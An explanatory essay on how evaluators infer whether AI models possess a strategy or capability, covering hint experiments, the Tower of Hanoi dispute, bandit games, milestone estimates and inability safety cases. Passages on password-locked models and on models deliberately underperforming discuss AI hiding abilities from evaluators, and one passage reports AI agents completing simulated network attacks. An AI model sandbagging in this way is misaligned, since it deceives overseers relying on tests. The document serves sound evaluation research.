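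How often a model uses a strategy and how much that strategy helps as a hint may still be related. Liang and colleagues put both on a common scale and averaged the difference between them over all strategies. The gap was 0.238 for the weakest of five models and 0.173 for the strongest, GPT-5.1. But there would also be a gap if the most common strategies were usually the best hints, as long as the two measures weren't exactly proportional. The study shows only that an evaluator can't tell how well a model can execute a strategy just from how often the model uses it.

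### Why the test needs an unguided baseline

Liang and colleagues introduce executability as whether a hint makes a correct answer more likely, but their formula gives only the chance of a correct answer with the hint. That chance can be low even when the hint raises it.

Suppose a model solves the cube problem in 98% of attempts when left alone and in 90% when told to use a bijection. The formula gives 0.90, which looks excellent, although the hint did harm. On a much harder problem, the same hint might raise the success rate from 2% to 12%. The formula then gives 0.12, which looks like a failure, although success became six times as likely. What the evaluator wants to know is

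effect of the hint = P(correct | problem, strategy) − P(correct | problem)

with the same model, wording and settings in both cases.

Without the second term, a strategy used mostly on easy problems will look easy to carry out. That could explain part of the contrast between human and model hints, since people and models didn't use a given type of strategy on the same problems. An irrelevant hint, such as advice about angle chasing on the cube problem, would also test whether the effect comes simply from the extra text in the prompt.

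Liang and colleagues do report results without hints to compare with results using sets of hints taken from similar problems. On held-out problems from their collection, Qwen3-8B solved 63.8% without hints, 66.0% with hints from human solutions and 65.4% with hints from model solutions. On AIME 2025, hints from human solutions raised its score from 67.3% to 70.7%. Over five runs of the 30 problems, that is a small gain, from 101 to 106 correct answers out of 150.

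For Qwen3-14B, human hints helped most in geometry and combinatorics, and geometry is where models least often use human strategies on their own. Liang and colleagues also sorted the model's wrong solutions by type of error. Human hints mainly reduced structural failures, such as a missed decomposition or case split, so they seem to help the model find an approach. Hints from model solutions mainly reduced algebra mistakes, so they seem to help it carry an approach out.

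A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the hint. GPT-5.1 checked solutions to 100 problems and found that correct ones were much more likely to carry out at least one suggested strategy properly. But some of these solutions might have used the strategy anyway, so the evaluator should also count how often it appears without the hint.

Failures need equally careful interpretation, because the hint may be inadequate. Human solutions tend to leave out steps that another person would fill in. Liang and colleagues describe a problem where a human strategy and a model's strategy each failed as hints on their own but worked together. A model that fails when told to "use a bijection" may only have needed to know what to match the towers with. A model may also fail because it had too few attempts. By default, the study's executability estimates used three attempts per hint, and a model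 that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing all three.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that giving reasoning models the algorithm for a puzzle didn't help them solve it. Of the several puzzles they used, the Tower of Hanoi caused the most argument. In it, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one.

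The standard method is recursive. It moves eight disks by moving the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and then the seven onto the largest disk. It moves the stack of seven in the same way, starting with the top six. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out the moves for small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They failed at about the same point when the prompt included the algorithm, and the same was true of a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models are limited in following logical steps.

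Shojaee and colleagues compare how models perform with and without the algorithm, but if supplying it makes no difference, the model may either be unable to use it or have known it already. They respond by pointing to the checkers puzzle, where supplying the solution didn't help either, even though it is probably less familiar. The models may still have known that solution, though, and the experiment didn't test this separately.

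Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models failed at writing out long answers, not at reasoning. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit fits the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. In the corrected version of the comment, Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before this limit, and therefore argues that they cut their answers short without having to. Lawsen cites one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

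Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, although there were too few trials for a precise figure. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, even if they were reciting the solution to a standard programming exercise. It doesn't show that they could carry out the method themselves, because the computer running the program carries out the steps.

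A shortage of space for the answer can't be the main reason models fail. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move came early, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks and within the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. A model that cut its answer short would leave a correct but unfinished list. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, though the exact point is uncertain because they ran only ten trials per size. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the puzzle and never ran out.

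Another of Lawsen's objections has held up better. In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, the larger versions had no solution, so failing them revealed nothing about the models. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to smaller versions. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini solved some that had 100 pairs. Before deciding that a model can't carry out a strategy, an evaluator should check that the strategy leads to a solution.

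### Small mistakes in long solutions

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) interpret the Hanoi results differently. They divide a task into planning, which is deciding what steps to take, and execution, which is carrying them out. They argue that the models know the plan but fail to execute it, since the models begin with many correct moves.

Researchers tested execution alone by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models didn't have to plan or recall anything from training. All but the smallest got the first sum right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

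If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, so a model would solve it only 8% of the time at 99% accuracy per move, but 77% of the time at 99.9%. A model can therefore fully understand the recursive method and still fail because its accuracy per move is slightly too low.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test whose results fit this explanation. The prompt told the models to choose which disk to move by writing the move's number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The puzzle always had ten disks, but the number of opening moves the models had to write varied. Accuracy fell as that number grew, in the way expected if small random errors accumulate.

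But a constant error rate doesn't fit Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly. If that means 95% of the time, it made a mistake on fewer than 0.2% of its moves. At that rate, it would have solved eight disks in about two out of three attempts, but it typically failed around move 40. Each move must have been harder with more disks, perhaps because the model had more positions to keep track of.

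Past mistakes can also raise the error rate. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models made more mistakes in later turns, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned in writing before answering didn't have this problem. They could also complete far more steps in one turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. So a failure at eight disks in early 2025 is weak evidence about what later models can do.

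An evaluator can find out why the model failed by making it write down the position after every move, as *LEAD* (2026) does with the optimal strategy already in the prompt. If the model writes the wrong position but makes the right move for the position it wrote, it is following the strategy but has lost track of the disks. If it writes the correct position but makes the wrong move, it has departed from the strategy.

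A simpler precaution is to test the strategy on the smallest problem that needs it. A model that applies the recursive method correctly to three or four disks has the strategy, and its failure at eight shows a limit on how long it can apply the method without help. For some purposes, only that limit matters. A user who needs all 255 moves for eight disks isn't helped by a model that has the strategy but makes a mistake at move 40, unless the model can write and run a program.

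### Describing a rule without following it

A model can fail to use a strategy it knows for reasons other than length. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had models play a game with several buttons, each giving random rewards around its own hidden average. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Always pressing the best button so far can mean missing a better one the player has never tried.

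A well-known rule for this game, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it. The player always presses the button with the highest score. This ensures that the player tries every button and returns to those whose averages are based on only a few presses.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out this rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations identified the correct button in 87% of cases, but after a correct calculation it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what they call the greedy choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. They give the figure as 64% in their introduction, so the exact share is unclear.

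This model could state the rule and do the arithmetic, which is most of what carrying out the strategy involves, but it then failed at the easiest step. An evaluator who asked it to explain the rule would conclude that it had the strategy, while one who only watched its button presses would conclude that it didn't, and both would be partly right.

The model failed mainly because it tried too few of the buttons. With ten buttons and no instructions about UCB, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only about 65% of them in 50 presses, and hardly any new ones after the tenth press. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. It could choose sensibly once it had the information, but didn't gather that information on its own. They tested only Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they call for the same research on the most advanced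 models.

### Knowledge that the answers don't show

A model's explanation can make it look more capable than its behaviour does, but its answers can also fail to show something it has stored. On 9% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, a classifier using the model's internal state ranked the correct answer first, even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers contained it.

Their measure of knowledge is useful here because it doesn't require the model to generate an answer. For each question, they pair right answers with wrong ones and compute the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If the right answer scores higher than eight of ten wrong ones, the model's knowledge of that fact is 0.8. The score can come from the model's internal state or from signals visible outside it, such as the probability of each answer or how likely the model is to reply "True" when asked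 whether an answer is correct.

Across the three models, the internal state gave a measure of knowledge that was on average 40% higher than any outside signal gave. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking a model whether an answer is correct is a little like giving it a strategy and asking whether it works. Even this easier test missed some of the knowledge that the classifier found.

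The result concerns facts in small open models, not strategies, but it suggests that a model can fail every ordinary test and still contain something relevant.

### Fine-tuning on a few examples

When hints fail, an evaluator who can change the model's parameters can fine-tune it (train it briefly) on a few solutions that use the missing strategy, then test it on new problems without a hint. A few examples probably contain too little information to teach a difficult method from scratch, so if the model quickly begins to use the strategy well, it probably already had most of what it needed.

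Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, the ability seemed to be missing, but the researchers knew the models had it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality solutions was often enough to fully restore it, and could restore abilities on other tasks too. Reinforcement learning also often worked, though the researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good solutions to train on.

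*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) continued this work with models whose abilities were harder to bring out. Prompts could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on a programming task.

In both studies, the researchers had hidden the ability through training. Further training may reverse this hiding more easily than it reverses a narrow habit with some other cause, so the success rates may not apply to strategies that are missing for ordinary reasons. Models may also underperform deliberately, and then their failures are poor evidence of what they can do, even when they have been given the strategy.

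The test is also uninformative if the evaluator uses too many examples. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 32,000 games played by UCB, a total of 1.6 million decisions, and it then did about as well as UCB. This achieved their goal of improving the model, but it would be worthless as a test of what the model knew beforehand, because 1.6 million examples are enough to teach a rule for pressing buttons.

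No fixed number of examples separates revealing a strategy from teaching it. A simple trick might take five examples to teach, and a subtle one thousands. It helps to fine-tune separate copies of the model on, say, 5, 20, 100 and 500 examples. A sharp improvement after five suggests that the model already had the strategy, while gradual improvement looks more like learning. Another copy should train on the same number of casework solutions. If it improves just as much on the new problems, the gain came from practice with the format or the subject.

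The new problems also have to differ from the examples. Five solutions about leftover cubes could teach a model only to put the leftover cube on top. A better test is the coin-toss problem that Gemini solved with the reflection principle, because that solution also uses a bijection but matches paths instead of towers. If a model that never used bijections solves it this way after training only on the cube solutions, the examples can't have supplied the matching of paths.

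Failed fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The training may have been too weak, as it seems to have been when Gupta's model trained on 4,012 solutions with multiplication or division and still hardly used either operation. The evaluator can test the fine-tuning procedure on strategies that the model is known to have but seldom uses. If the procedure elicits only six in ten of those, an evaluator who began with even odds that the model has the strategy in question should still see a 29% chance of it after a failure.

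## How is the inference made about agents and dangerous capabilities?

An agent is a model that acts through tools. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Most tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, use long tasks of this kind. If an agent fails every run, the failure count doesn't show how close it came. Evaluators therefore often lay out a path to the goal in advance and record how far along it the agent gets. This path works like a reference set containing one strategy.

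### Scoring progress along one path

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the attack in three of them. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. An agent that always stopped at step 22 would have the same average but never finish, so the average means little without the number of complete runs.

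Scoring an agent against a fixed path can also penalise it for working differently. *DataClawBench* (2026), a test of financial data analysis, reduces this problem by crediting an intermediate result whatever method produced it. If the agent gets a later result right, the judge may assume it achieved the earlier ones too. This is fairer to an agent that takes a shortcut, but it can credit the agent with steps it skipped, so the score no longer shows which route it took.

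Checking only the final result has a different drawback, which is that code can pass the tests and still not be usable. When METR (2025), an organisation that measures what agents can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real software issues to resolve, its code passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found none that the maintainers could have used without changes.

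### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues (2024) used milestones to estimate how often an agent would complete a task that it almost never completes. As Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe it, the method multiplies the success rates of successive steps:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of completing the second milestone once the first is done. To measure it, the evaluator starts the agent with the first milestone already completed by a human-written solution or by one of the agent's successful runs.

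Testing each milestone separately takes far fewer runs than testing the whole task. If an agent passes each of three milestones 10% of the time, an evaluator would need about 1,000 full runs to see it complete the task once, but 50 runs at each milestone would produce about five successes at each.

The formula assumes that every successful run passes every milestone in order. Suppose the task is to find the average rent in a city, and the evaluator's milestones are to download a table of listings, remove the duplicates and compute the average. The agent tries this in 60% of runs. It downloads the table in 50% of those runs, then removes the duplicates correctly 40% of the time and computes the average correctly 50% of the time. In the other 40% of runs, it looks for a published report that gives the average, and it finds the right figure 75% of the time.

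- The milestone estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%.
- The true success rate is 6% + 0.4 × 0.75 = 36%.

The method counts every run that uses the report as a failure at the first milestone, because the agent never downloads the table. If the agent couldn't remove duplicates at all, the estimate would be zero, but the true rate would be 30%.

### Letting a person choose the next action

For tasks where milestones don't help, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. At each step the model generates N actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A person goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress.

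The further down the list the person has to go, the more help the agent has received. If the person picks proposal number i, the method counts log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is equivalent to giving the step a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). The probability is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the person picks the first, first and third proposals in a three-step run, the run's estimated probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

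The estimate can be too low because it assigns a 50% chance even to actions the agent would always have taken. An agent that needs no help on a ten-step task gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024.

### Testing both methods

Højmark and colleagues compared the two methods with actual success rates on ten small tasks, using GPT-4o and, for the easier ones, GPT-3.5. They ran each whole task 100 times and took 100 samples per milestone. These are some of the results:

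| Task | Correct final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Solve puzzles hidden in a series of folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Write three linked scripts | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Change a script, run it and change it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone estimate was below the actual success rate on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the actual rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. But when a run counted as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate value correctly and in order, as the method assumes, the rate fell outside the interval on only one task, so the arithmetic works when that assumption holds.

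Only part of the shortfall comes from unlisted routes. An agent that did every step but forgot to submit an intermediate value would also fail the strict grading and pass the lenient one. But Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, which favours the method. They expect a larger bias on complex tasks, such as fixing a large program, where an agent can sensibly start in several places.

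Expert best-of-N did much worse, and its estimates were largely unrelated to the actual rates. The doubling task has eight milestones, and accepting the first proposal at all eight gives 1/256, or 0.4%, which is the estimate the task received.

The guided runs can still be informative if the evaluator ignores the probability. If a person reaches the goal by choosing only among the agent's proposals, the agent can propose every action the strategy needs. It may not be able to tell which proposals are good, since the person made the choices. The person may also pass over an unfamiliar action that would have worked.

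For The Last Ones, AISI runs the attack from start to finish and counts the completed runs, so it doesn't have to multiply the success rates of individual steps. This is practical when an agent finishes three times in ten, but much less so when the expected rate is one in a million.

### When the agent fails at every milestone

If an agent fails every run at some milestone, multiplying the success rates for each milestone gives zero, which is too low for a safety estimate. Phuong and colleagues instead used a Bayesian calculation to set an upper limit on the chance that one complete run would succeed. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone, and the upper limit was below 1 in 2,700.

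But a deployed agent gets more than one try. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many tries an agent can have, given those forty failures, if its chance of ever finishing is to stay below 1% with 97.5% confidence. At that confidence, the failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each milestone.

The answer depends on what happens after a failure. If the agent has to start again from the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. The forty failures cover at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same failures cover just 10 attempts.

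Both figures depend on the assumptions that the agent can't reach the goal by another route and that it does no better from positions it reaches by itself than from those the evaluator prepared. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge, the milestone tests can't confirm the second assumption, and the first would be false if the agent had an unlisted route, however many failures the evaluator had collected.

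### Having an idea and building it

To find out whether an agent lacks an idea or can't put it into practice, an evaluator can supply the idea. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3 through a series of records, each with its own published program.

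In each of 19 tasks, an agent gets the program behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It works either without a hint or with one or more of three hints about what the human contestant changed: pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in ordinary prose, or a short paper. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

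If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it scores 50%. Zhao and colleagues tried five ways of organising the agent's search, and the ranges below cover all five:

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
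| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

An agent without a hint could have scored well with any improvement, including one that no contestant had thought of. The low scores in the first row therefore mean that the agents found neither the human idea nor an equally good one of their own.

Describing the idea in prose helped o3-mini little, while pseudocode, which also shows much of the construction, at least doubled its score. So o3-mini seems to have had trouble turning an idea into a working program, not just coming up with one. Even with pseudocode, it recovered less than half of the improvement.

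DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes the hint described and broke the program. Without a hint, agents often left the program almost unchanged, which neither improves nor breaks it. A lower score with a hint can therefore mean that the agent attempted the strategy.

One record relied on FlexAttention, a programming tool that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. The agents did poorly on it, and missing knowledge was an obvious explanation, so Zhao and colleagues gave them a description of the tool with examples. With the description, o3-mini's score fell from 10% to 6%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 9% to 7%.

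In another test, o3-mini had all three hints but built on its own programs instead of the human ones. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human program. Prepared starting points can therefore make an agent look better than it would be on its own, which is the opposite of the error that unlisted routes cause.

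All four models came out in the first half of 2025, so these scores are poor evidence of what current agents can build. The comparison between hint levels would work equally well on newer models.

### The argument from inability

When a developer cites failed tests as a reason to release a model, the argument often takes the form of a safety case, which sets out in a structured way why a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument is a safety case which claims that the model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without any restrictions on it. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the standard version into six claims:

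- A red team has identified the strategies that users or the model could use to cause such harm.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them can't carry out those strategies.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
- The model will still be unable to do the tasks after anything it learns, or any changes to it, while it is in use.
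- The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model are.

A developer who has established all this is relying on much more than the absence of harmful strategies in testing. The fine-tuning is meant to rule out the possibility that the model has the ability but rarely shows it or deliberately underperforms.

The list of strategies is harder to defend. Proxy tasks cover only the strategies the red team thought of, so a model that takes a different route, as the agent did when it found the average rent in a report, can fail every proxy task and still be dangerous. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a checklist of possible flaws in such arguments. It recommends including at least one threat that nobody is discussing in the literature. It also warns against circular evidence, such as an evaluation whose designers assumed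 from the start that AI systems lack the ability in question.

Some developers also test general abilities that a dangerous strategy would require. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft checks its most advanced models for "leading indicators" of high-risk capabilities, using benchmarks of advanced skills such as mathematical reasoning. It includes only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so there is room to detect improvement. These tests don't depend on anyone listing the right strategies, but a low score is reassuring only if every dangerous strategy needs the ability being tested.

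### How much effort counts as enough?

An agent can't use a strategy that takes more work than the evaluator allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at AISI measured how results change with the token budget, the limit on how much text an agent can read and write during a run. They also let agents submit more than one answer.

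On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added about 12 points. A larger budget barely changed the score on a medical benchmark.

In the security tests, all ten models that attempted 71 short hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, another security test, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. When scores are still rising at the limit, the evaluator has measured what the model does with that budget but not the most it can do. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets, so evaluators can underrate a new generation if they use a budget that was adequate for the previous one.

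On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. An attacker can often see whether an attempt has worked, so a test without feedback may be harder than a real attack.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, describing the test conditions, and comparing models at equal budgets. A developer who claims that an agent is unable to do something should also state how many attempts it made, which tools it had, and how it performed after fine-tuning.

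To exclude lucky results, McFadyen and colleagues treat a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two independent runs. This rule suits their comparison of model generations, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it could hide the most important result, which is that the model occasionally succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs.

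### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Even after thorough tests, a strategy that nobody tried may appear later. In one round of tests, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated network, in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished it in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concludes that capabilities can jump without the release of a new model. A claim that the earlier version couldn't do something wouldn't have covered the later one.

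Developers can reply that waiting for proof would mean never deciding, and the number of tests required supports them. Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task within a million attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this takes about 1,200 failed tests if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Even 16 million failures wouldn't rule out the agent succeeding by another route.

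In practice, a developer can leave a safety margin by giving the agent more help than a user is likely to have, such as a larger budget, hints or an expert who picks its actions, and treating success under those conditions as a warning. It could also tighten its safeguards once an agent completes half of a task's milestones. If the agent fails even with the extra help, it would probably have to improve a lot before it became dangerous.

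A margin protects against an untried strategy only if that strategy is about as hard as the ones in the tests. The agent that couldn't remove duplicates from a table of rents seemed unlikely to find the average, but it could have found the report with a single search. Repeating the tests reduces this risk, especially after further training or when the agent gets new tools, because each round gives the evaluators another chance to notice a strategy they missed.

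Margins also shrink as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says reasonable inability arguments are possible for early systems but predicts they will become less important, because models will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds if progress continues. Developers would then have to argue that a model won't use its dangerous capabilities, or let others use them, to cause unacceptable harm.
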